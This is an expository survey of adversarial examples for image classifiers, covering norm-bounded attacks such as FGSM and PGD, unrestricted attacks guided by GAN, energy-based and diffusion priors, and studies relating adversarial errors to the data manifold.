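# Diffusion models and energy-based models as priors for generating adversarial images

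## Adversarial images, generative models and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input built to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would still give it its original or intended label. Here the inputs are images, and the classifiers are neural networks that sort them into classes such as "panda", "stop sign" or the digit 7. The network under attack is called the victim classifier. For some years, nearly all research on adversarial examples studied images whose pixels had been changed too little for a person to notice. Newer work drops this restriction and uses a generative model to keep the search for errors among plausible images. A generative model learns from a large collection of images what such images look like and can then produce new ones. Energy-based models and diffusion models suit this purpose especially well because both supply a direction in which an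 image becomes more probable, and an attacker can combine it with the direction in which the classifier's error grows.

### The smallest change that alters a prediction

The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

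$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss for the label $l$. The loss is what training minimises, and a low loss for $l$ means that the network assigns $l$ a high probability. They made AlexNet, an early network for the ImageNet photograph collection, classify assorted pictures as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image.

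The size of the change explains little about why adversarial images fool classifiers. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data. An attack that succeeds on classifiers the attacker did not use to compute it is said to transfer.

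What matters is the direction of the change, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why a bad direction is so easy to find. Suppose a classifier only computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the pixels. Adding $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ moves every pixel by at most $\epsilon$, but all the small moves push the sum the same way. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $a$ the sum grows by $\epsilon a n$, which is large whenever $n$ is large. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same trick. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

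$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $L(x,y)$ is the loss for the correct label $y$ and $\nabla_x$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ it gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" limits the largest change to any one pixel, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, to $\epsilon$. The reason given is that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to a change smaller than that. This argument only covers very small $\epsilon$, though. A limit of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, and its only justification on MNIST is that people can still read the digits.

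Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the step and made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then returns any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. For example, a pixel might start at 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. If brightening the pixel raises the loss each time, it reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection sets it back to 128. To produce a particular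 wrong label, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that label. Attacks that must keep the image within a fixed pixel distance of the original are called norm-bounded attacks.

PGD can also be used for defence, through adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that PGD generates against it as it learns. Under their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues' networks reached 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They left better notions of perceptual similarity than the $\ell_\infty$ limit to future research.

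### Why pixel distance is a poor stand-in for meaning

The limit on how much an image may be altered is a proxy for human judgment of whether it still shows the same thing. Some changes within the limit alter what the image shows, while some larger changes do not.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift produces a large pixel distance but makes almost no difference to a viewer. A norm-bounded attack will miss a classifier's errors on such images. Small pixel changes can also alter an image's meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also pasted a pineapple over the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph. That edit had a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) size of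 19, and random noise of the same size left the goldfinch clearly recognisable.

Tramèr and colleagues then asked how much this matters for classifiers that count as robust. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they searched for the closest image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and copied over just enough of the difference. The attack counted as a success when more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. Within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, the automated version succeeded on 37% of the digits and a handmade version on 88%. They showed these images to a classifier with a mathematical certificate that no change within 0.4 could alter its answer on 87% of the test digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same even in cases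 where it should have changed.

Tramèr and colleagues show why the search for a better distance will probably fail, at least in general. A distance is aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images with the same label lie closer than any image with a different label. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every image perfectly by picking the nearest example, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, compared human perception with every pixel norm from $p=0$ to $p=\infty$, and with several alternatives such as structural similarity and distances between the internal features of a deep network, and found that none of them fitted. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and half of those did so because earlier papers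 had.

### Dropping the limit

An unrestricted adversarial example has no pixel-distance limit; it only has to keep its meaning for people. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave this a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let $o(x)$ be the label that people give to $x$. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier $f$ are then

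$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \;:\; o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

Norm-bounded adversarial examples are a special case of unrestricted ones. In Song and colleagues' example of a stop sign, an attacker restricted to small changes puts stickers on an existing sign, whereas an unrestricted attacker can make a new sign in a different font or size, as long as drivers recognise it.

Freedom from the limit has a price. There is no longer an original photograph from which to copy the label, so the attacker needs some other reason to believe that a new image shows a 7. Song and colleagues took that reason from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN a generator network turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and each improves against the other. Their variant, the AC-GAN, also takes a class label as input and trains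 an auxiliary classifier $c$ alongside. After training they left the generator $g$ fixed and searched over $z$, which is the latent code of the image, minimising three terms at once:

$$-\log f(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x)\;+\;\lambda_1\,d(z,z^0)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y_{\text{seen}}\mid x),\qquad x=g(z,y_{\text{seen}}).$$

Here $y_{\text{seen}}$ is the class that people should see in the image $x$, $y_{\text{wrong}}$ is the label that the attacker wants from the victim classifier, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The term with $f$ steers the search towards images that the victim classifier labels as $y_{\text{wrong}}$. The penalty $d(z,z^0)$ is the average distance by which the entries of $z$ fall outside a small tolerance around the entries of a random starting point $z^0$. Without it, the search might return the same image every time. The term with $c$ steers the search towards images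 that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to $y_{\text{seen}}$, on the hypothesis that $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes.

Song and colleagues tried this on MNIST against two classifiers with certificates of robustness to pixel changes up to 0.1. Every generated image was misclassified by construction, so five crowd workers labelled each one to check which digit it showed. The majority confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. The certificates capped the success rate of any norm-bounded attack at 35.0% and 5.8% respectively. Song and colleagues note that this does not refute the certificates, which never covered such images. Among the images meant as a 1, the workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%.

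Song and colleagues also tested realism by showing workers a generated digit next to a real one and asking them to pick out the synthetic image. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Workers were right 76.8% of the time with the GAN images, compared with 92.9% for PGD images with a perturbation limit large enough to reach a similar success rate. The GAN digits were therefore harder to detect, but workers could still usually tell them from real ones.

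Later work found further weaknesses. The auxiliary classifier is also a neural network and can accept images that people would not recognise as anything, which is why *AT-GAN* (2019) treats human evaluation as a necessary part of the method. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly defends a classifier against the attack. The generator stays fixed, so once the classifier is correct throughout the region being searched, the attack finds nothing. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) adds that a GAN is trained only on ordinary random codes, so codes that an attacker has pushed towards an error tend to produce distorted images. Sometimes they produce "flipped-label" images, where the generator draws the attacker's target class and the victim classifier labels it correctly.

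The idea spread anyway. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) announced a public contest for defences, with a dataset of birds and bicycles. Other attackers recoloured walls and clothing, altered textures, or changed hair colour in portraits, and from 2023 they increasingly used diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen papers that use diffusion against image classifiers.

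### Energy, score and Langevin dynamics

An MNIST image consists of 784 pixel values, and almost every choice of those values looks like static. Recognizable digits vary in far fewer ways, such as their slant, the thickness of their strokes and whether a loop is closed. Researchers therefore assume that natural images lie near a lower-dimensional region of pixel space, called the data manifold. Following a classifier's gradient does not necessarily keep an image near this manifold. An attacker can therefore use a generative prior, which is a trained model of the image distribution, to favour plausible images during the search.

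An energy-based model is the most direct form of such a prior. A neural network $E_\theta$, with trained parameters $\theta$, assigns a single number to every image, the energy, and low energy means high probability:

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\int \exp(-E_\theta(x))\,dx .$$

The constant $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is out of reach. If every pixel of an MNIST image could only be black or white, the integral would become a sum over $2^{784}$ images, roughly $10^{236}$ of them. Fortunately a search needs only the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the image:

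$$\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x) = -\nabla_x E_\theta(x)-\nabla_x\log Z_\theta = -\nabla_x E_\theta(x).$$

The constant vanishes because it is the same for every image $x$. Computing the score takes one backward pass through the network, about as much compute as a PGD gradient. The constant also cancels when comparing two images, so the difference in their log densities is a difference in energy. But the constant depends on $\theta$, so it still makes training difficult, and energies from separately trained models are not comparable.

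To draw a sample from the model one can use Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly steps along the score and adds fresh Gaussian noise. With step size $\eta$, one step is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_k)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

A model with a single pixel and energy $E(x)=x^2/2$ defines the standard bell curve. The score at $x=3$ is $-3$, so with $\eta=0.1$ the step moves the pixel to 2.85 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Without the noise, every run would converge to $x=0$, the most probable value. The noise keeps the pixel moving, and with small steps and enough time it visits each value in proportion to its density. Runs on real images are finite, so the result depends on where they start and when they end.

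The log of a product of densities is the sum of their logs, so the product's score is the sum of their scores. An attacker can add the gradient of the victim classifier's log probability for a wrong label to the prior's score and run the same procedure, which then samples from the product of the prior and the classifier's probability for that label.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model reaches the score by way of noise. Its forward process takes a clean image $x_0$ and degrades it over $T$ steps. With small numbers $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T$ chosen in advance,

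$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big),$$

which means that each step shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. Write $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of $\alpha_1$ up to $\alpha_t$. Since Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is again Gaussian, one can jump to any step directly:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

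$\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1, when the image is nearly intact, and falls close to 0 by the end, when only noise remains.

Training consists of making such noisy images and having a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ guess the noise $\epsilon$, with the squared error as the loss. The reverse process then starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Each step draws from a Gaussian

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t),\ \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\big),\qquad \mu_\theta(x_t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big).$$

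So the mean is the current image minus a fraction of the predicted noise, with the result slightly rescaled. The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the score: $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)\approx-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. This is the score of the noisy images at step $t$, which approaches the score of clean images only as the noise level approaches zero.

Solving the jump formula for $x_0$, with the network's guess in place of the true noise, gives the denoised estimate, which Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, use in their attack:

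$$\hat x_{0|t}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big).$$

Tweedie's formula shows that $\hat x_{0|t}$ is the average of all clean images that could have led to $x_t$, provided that the network predicts the noise as well as possible. Early in sampling, when $x_t is very noisy, these images differ widely, so the estimate is blurred. An attacker can give an ordinary classifier $\hat x_{0|t}$ instead of $x_t$, because the classifier was not trained on images full of noise.

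Attacks often use a deterministic sampler known as DDIM (for denoising diffusion implicit model). It computes the denoised estimate and then adds the predicted noise back at the next lower level, with no fresh randomness:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_{0|t}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

If the sampling steps involve no randomness, they can be run backwards, at least approximately. DDIM inversion does this to find the noise that reproduces a given photograph, and an attacker can then alter this noise and generate the picture again. Purification uses the forward and reverse processes as a defence. It adds noise to an incoming image and denoises it with a diffusion model before classification, to try to remove any adversarial change along with the noise.

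All this takes a lot of computation for large images, and latent diffusion reduces the amount. It uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network $\mathcal{E}$ that compresses an image into a smaller array $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$ and a decoder network $\mathcal{D}$ that approximately restores it, so that $\mathcal{D}(z_0)\approx x$. The diffusion model operates on $z$ by the same formulas, and the decoder turns the final result into pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, works this way. An attacker who wants the victim classifier's gradient with respect to $z$ has to compute it through the decoder as well.

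### Two standard forms of guidance

A plain diffusion model produces any image that resembles its training data. Guidance adds a further gradient to the steps of the sampler, in order to obtain images of one kind. Bayes' rule shows which gradient to add for a class $y$:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model supplies the score of the noisy image, and a classifier $p_\phi$ that somebody has trained on noisy images can supply the rest. In classifier guidance the sampler accordingly shifts the mean of each reverse step:

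$$\hat\mu_\theta(x_t)=\mu_\theta(x_t)+s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t).$$

The multiplier $s$ is the guidance strength. At $s=1$ the formula follows Bayes' rule. Larger values act as though the classifier were more certain than it is, which makes samples more typical of the class but less varied. *AdvDiff* omits the factor $\Sigma_\theta$ from the formula, while Zhang and colleagues keep it in their derivation. Where the factor is missing, $s$ has to absorb it. Because the variance shrinks during sampling, a fixed $s$ is then equivalent to a different multiplier in the full formula at each step. Guidance strengths from two papers can therefore be compared only after checking each paper's formula.

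Classifier-free guidance manages without a separate classifier. The developer trains one network that accepts a class label as an extra input, and during training replaces the label at times by an empty one, $\varnothing$. The network can then predict noise with or without knowledge of the class, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big).$$

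By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$, so the difference in the brackets is, up to a negative factor, the gradient of a classifier implicit in the diffusion model. Setting $w=1$ gives ordinary sampling for class $y$. The notation varies here too, and *AdvDiff* uses $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ in its algorithm, where ordinary sampling corresponds to $w=0$.

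An adversarial attack can combine both forms of guidance. Classifier-free guidance steers the sampler towards the class that people are supposed to see, and an added gradient from the victim classifier steers it towards a wrong label. That gradient pushes towards images that the diffusion model may not have been trained to produce, so a large guidance strength may move the sampler away from the data.

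### Four properties that papers run together

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) describes unrestricted adversarial examples as realistic new inputs that mislead a model "while remaining on the benign data manifold". Dai and colleagues write that their examples follow the data distribution $p(x\mid y)$ and are visually indistinguishable from clean images. These descriptions combine different properties, and an image can have some without the others. It can lie on the support of the data (the region where the true distribution can produce images), have high density under a trained model, keep its label for people (label preservation), and look real to them.

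An image can keep its label even when it lies outside the support of the data distribution. In MNIST, the corners of every image are black. If someone changes one corner pixel in an image of a 7 to a faint grey, the digit is still a 7 and most viewers would not notice the change, but the process that produced MNIST would never have generated this image. Tramèr and colleagues account for this in their definitions, which include inputs whose label people agree on but which have probability zero under the data distribution.

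An image with high density under a model does not necessarily resemble the data. The standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet nearly all of its samples lie at a distance of about 28 (the square root of 784) from it, so the point of highest density looks nothing like the samples. A search that only maximizes density may likewise end at a smooth, empty image. Conversely, a real photograph of an unusual scene is on the support of the data distribution by definition, but the model may well give it a low density. An energy-based model also gives every possible image, including static, a density above zero, so its density alone does not determine which images are on the manifold.

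An image can also look real without keeping its intended label, or keep the label without looking real. The flipped-label images are realistic pictures of the wrong class. The generator was asked for class $y$ but drew the target class convincingly, and a careless count would record the result as a successful attack. The GAN digits of Song and colleagues show the opposite case. People confirmed the intended digit for most of them, but picked out the synthetic image about three times in four.

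Whether an image looks real also has to be judged against a reference. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) sets three conditions for an unrestricted adversarial example made from an existing image. People must give it the same label as the original, the victim classifier must misclassify it after classifying the original correctly, and people must rate it as hardly more modified than unaltered images from the same source. Because the reference is the source rather than an ideal photograph, an attacked image that shares the low resolution and odd lighting of many ImageNet pictures passes, whereas a glossy one from a modern generator may stand out.

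The usual measurements cover these properties unevenly. Attack success rate, the share of generated images that the tested classifier gets wrong, measures none of the four. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images in the feature space of a standard network, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. Because FID describes a set as a whole, a modest number of images with flipped labels may not raise it much. Label preservation and realism require human judges. There is no general test for whether an image lies in the support, because nobody has an equation for the manifold of natural photographs. Experimenters who want to measure distance to a manifold have had to create synthetic data whose manifold they know.

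## Attacks on data whose manifold is known: spheres and synthetic letters

In 2018 two groups built datasets whose manifolds were known exactly, and their results seem at first to conflict. On concentric spheres, an accurate network misclassified points on the manifold that were close to typical data points, while on synthetic letters, norm-bounded attacks moved images off the manifold in a direction almost perpendicular to it.

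### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first released as "Adversarial Spheres", uses data from two concentric spheres in $n$-dimensional space. Points in one class have length $\|x\|_2 = 1$, and points in the other have length 1.3. Each class supplies half of the data, distributed uniformly over its sphere. A point is on the manifold exactly when it has one of these two lengths, and its length then determines its true label. A classifier can therefore label every point on the manifold correctly by comparing its length with a threshold between 1 and 1.3.

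The main experiment used 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million fresh points. It made no errors on another 10 million test points from each sphere.

They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that they call the manifold attack:

$$\max_{\hat x}\; L(\hat x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat x\|_2=\|x\|_2 .$$

After each step, the attack rescales the point to its original length. The point can therefore move anywhere on its sphere but never leaves it, so its true label cannot change. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

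Gilmer and colleagues also kept the attack running to find the worst errors it could reach. They took a flat slice through the space along two such adversarial directions, and the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. A single circle takes up almost none of a sphere in 500 dimensions, so random testing is very unlikely to hit it. Below 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, which doesn't prove there were none.

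A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still badly wrong. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. It separates the two spheres only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx 0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training data, the network found such a solution. With a million training points, well over half of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, yet 20 million random test points again revealed no error. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can concentrate the length in coordinates whose coefficients are all wrong in the same direction.

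More training did not necessarily help. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution, the attack could find errors again after 1,000 training steps, because training lowers the average loss without constraining the worst case.

### Why a small error rate puts an error nearby

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the spheres this closeness follows from the error rate alone. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ its share of the sphere, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest member of $E$. If $\mu(E)$ is at most one half, then

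$$d(E)\le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

The proof starts from a theorem of Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman (1977), which shows that a given amount of error lies farthest from the rest of the sphere when it forms a round cap at one pole. The squares of the $n$ coordinates of a point on the unit sphere sum to 1, so a single coordinate of a random point is typically only about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and its distribution is close to a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore begins about $2.33/\sqrt{500}\approx 0.10$ above the equator. Nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from an error. Even at an error rate of one in ten million, the cap begins at about 0.23, so the measured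 distance of 0.18 is unsurprising.

The theorem holds for any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on datasets of different sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that the theorem allows. So the networks were about as robust as their error rates permitted, and no special flaw in the architecture is needed to explain the errors.

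The theorem assumes that the data cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly and that the classifier errs on some share of it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) relaxes the first assumption, requiring only that each class have a density function on the sphere, and its result also holds for any decision boundary. The second assumption fails for a classifier without errors, so the bound does not apply to it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) derives a feature of the sphere data that gives a near-perfect classifier even under attack. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) offers a more general method, but its guarantee on the spheres covers smaller perturbations than the best possible classifier would withstand.

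For real images, the first assumption is the weak one. Most of the variation in MNIST runs along about 100 of its 784 principal directions. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct an artificial error set that contains 1% of the digits, even though the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. No trained network has such an error set, but the example rules out a theorem for MNIST that depends only on the error rate. An ordinary convolutional network got 0.7% of the digits wrong, and its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues got 1.4% wrong, but its estimated distance was 5.0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

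### Letters with known generating factors

A sphere in 500 dimensions is also an odd model of an image manifold, because its surface has 499 dimensions and only one direction leads off it. The manifold of natural images is thought to have few dimensions and many directions leading off it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduces a dataset closer to that description. Its FONTS images show the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, at 28 by 28 pixels, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. The letter, the typeface and six numbers for these transformations determine every pixel. Stutz and colleagues made the drawing program differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how the classifier's loss changes when, for example, the letter tilts slightly further.

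They compared two attacks. The norm-bounded one was PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack left the pixels alone and searched over the generating factors $z$ of the letter:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the drawing program and $\zeta$ the change to the factors. Every image this attack produces is a properly drawn letter. By their definition it counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. The norm-bounded attack produced what looked like random noise, while the on-manifold attack turned or stretched the letter. Errors on the manifold were much harder to find.

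To measure how far the norm-bounded examples had strayed, Stutz and colleagues searched for the closest image $\pi(\tilde x)$ that the drawing program could make to each attacked image $\tilde x$. The closest image was almost always the letter from which the attack had started. With $\delta$ for the perturbation, that means

$$\|\tilde x-\pi(\tilde x)\|_2\approx\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

so the perturbation had almost no component along the manifold. The search kept the letter and typeface fixed, which makes the measured distances upper limits, strictly speaking. The result also held for a second attack, by Carlini and Wagner.

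They explain this by supposing that training has made the loss equally low at every point of the manifold near $x$. Moving along the manifold then doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction and must point straight off the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the manifold. The premise can only be approximately true, since the on-manifold attack did find places where the loss was high.

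### On-manifold errors as generalization errors

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images and attacked each classifier. As the training set grew and the test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The success rate of the norm-bounded attack hardly changed, except against adversarially trained networks. Against fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% regardless of their test error.

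They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalization errors. Such an image could have come from the data distribution, the classifier gets it wrong, and a large enough test set would contain similar images. This is correct almost by definition, but the test set may have to be very large. On the spheres, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, although the attack found errors a short distance from typical points.

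The two datasets behave so differently because their manifolds differ in dimension. The sphere argument depends on the dimension of the manifold itself, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is a small distance when $n$ is 500. The letters have only six generating factors, which give an attacker far fewer directions to move in, so an error on a small part of the letter manifold need not be close to most letters.

If on-manifold errors are generalization errors, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues replaced training letters with the hardest variants the on-manifold attack could find. On FONTS this lowered the test error considerably, especially with few training images, and random changes to the factors did not have the same effect. Networks trained on norm-bounded adversarial examples, by contrast, needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normally trained networks.

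### When the manifold has to be learned

No drawing program exists for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained generators instead, on EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces). Each generator was a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained together with a GAN's discriminator so that the decoded images look real. The attack changes the code that the encoder produces.

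Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class so that attacks would not change an image's true class. They reasoned that a decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s. The attacks made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. When a single generator covered all classes, some attacked digits turned into other digits, even though the researchers had cut the limit on changes to the code from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on the images from this single generator slightly lowered test accuracy.

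The learned generators also produced some images that do not belong to the data, including a misshapen A, and most of the attacked CelebA faces were not very realistic. As a result, the benefit of on-manifold training shrank. It persisted on FONTS with a learned generator and remained significant on EMNIST, but largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. An error found through a learned generator can therefore occur because the classifier fails on an image that belongs to the data or because the generator produced one that does not.

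### Two accounts of ordinary adversarial examples

According to the first account, norm-bounded attacks work because they move images off the manifold, into a region where the classifier had no training data. The distances on FONTS support this account. *GeoDetect* (2026), a study of detecting attacked inputs, also supports it for CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. The attacks moved images' vectors in directions that are rare among clean images. But this is evidence about the network's internal features, and the pixels could behave differently.

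The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that all adversarial examples are off the manifold. The lack of training data off the manifold also doesn't explain why the decision boundary runs so close to the images in particular directions. Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation takes an image off the manifold too, but it seldom changes the prediction.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for that closeness. If the image manifold is pictured as a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it, they argue that training lays the decision boundary almost flat against the sheet rather than upright between the two classes. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends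 slightly to pass below the cats and above the guacamole. These shallow dents are enough to classify the images correctly because the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet. A tiny step in that direction crosses the boundary, and since the step does not lead towards real pictures of guacamole, the perturbation looks like noise.

They could watch both phases in small networks trained on data from a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and ran PGD three times: once without constraint, once only along the manifold and once only perpendicular to it. They also divided the length of each unconstrained perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A high ratio means the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

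| Dataset | Distance needed along the manifold (free attack = 100%) | Distance needed off the manifold | Length ratio measured | Length ratio expected for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 364% | 103% | 3.68 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 623% | 101% | 5.59 | 4.89 |
| ImageNet | 570% | 102% | 5.5 | 6.48 |

The distances fit the model well. An attacker who has to stay on the manifold must go about four to six times as far as an unrestricted one, while an attacker who has to leave it must go almost no farther. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the on-manifold changes also made visual sense, such as giving a plane the shorter wings of a bird.

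The length ratios are weaker evidence, because in a space with many more directions off the manifold than along it, almost any vector is close to perpendicular to the manifold. The adversarial perturbations were less perpendicular than random ones on MNIST and ImageNet, and slightly more perpendicular on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder is also only a rough guide to the manifold. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a photograph and its reconstruction, whereas the free attack needed a distance of only about 0.3. It is also hard to confirm that the decision boundary clings to the manifold in high dimensions, because an untrained network's boundary already lies close to the images. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

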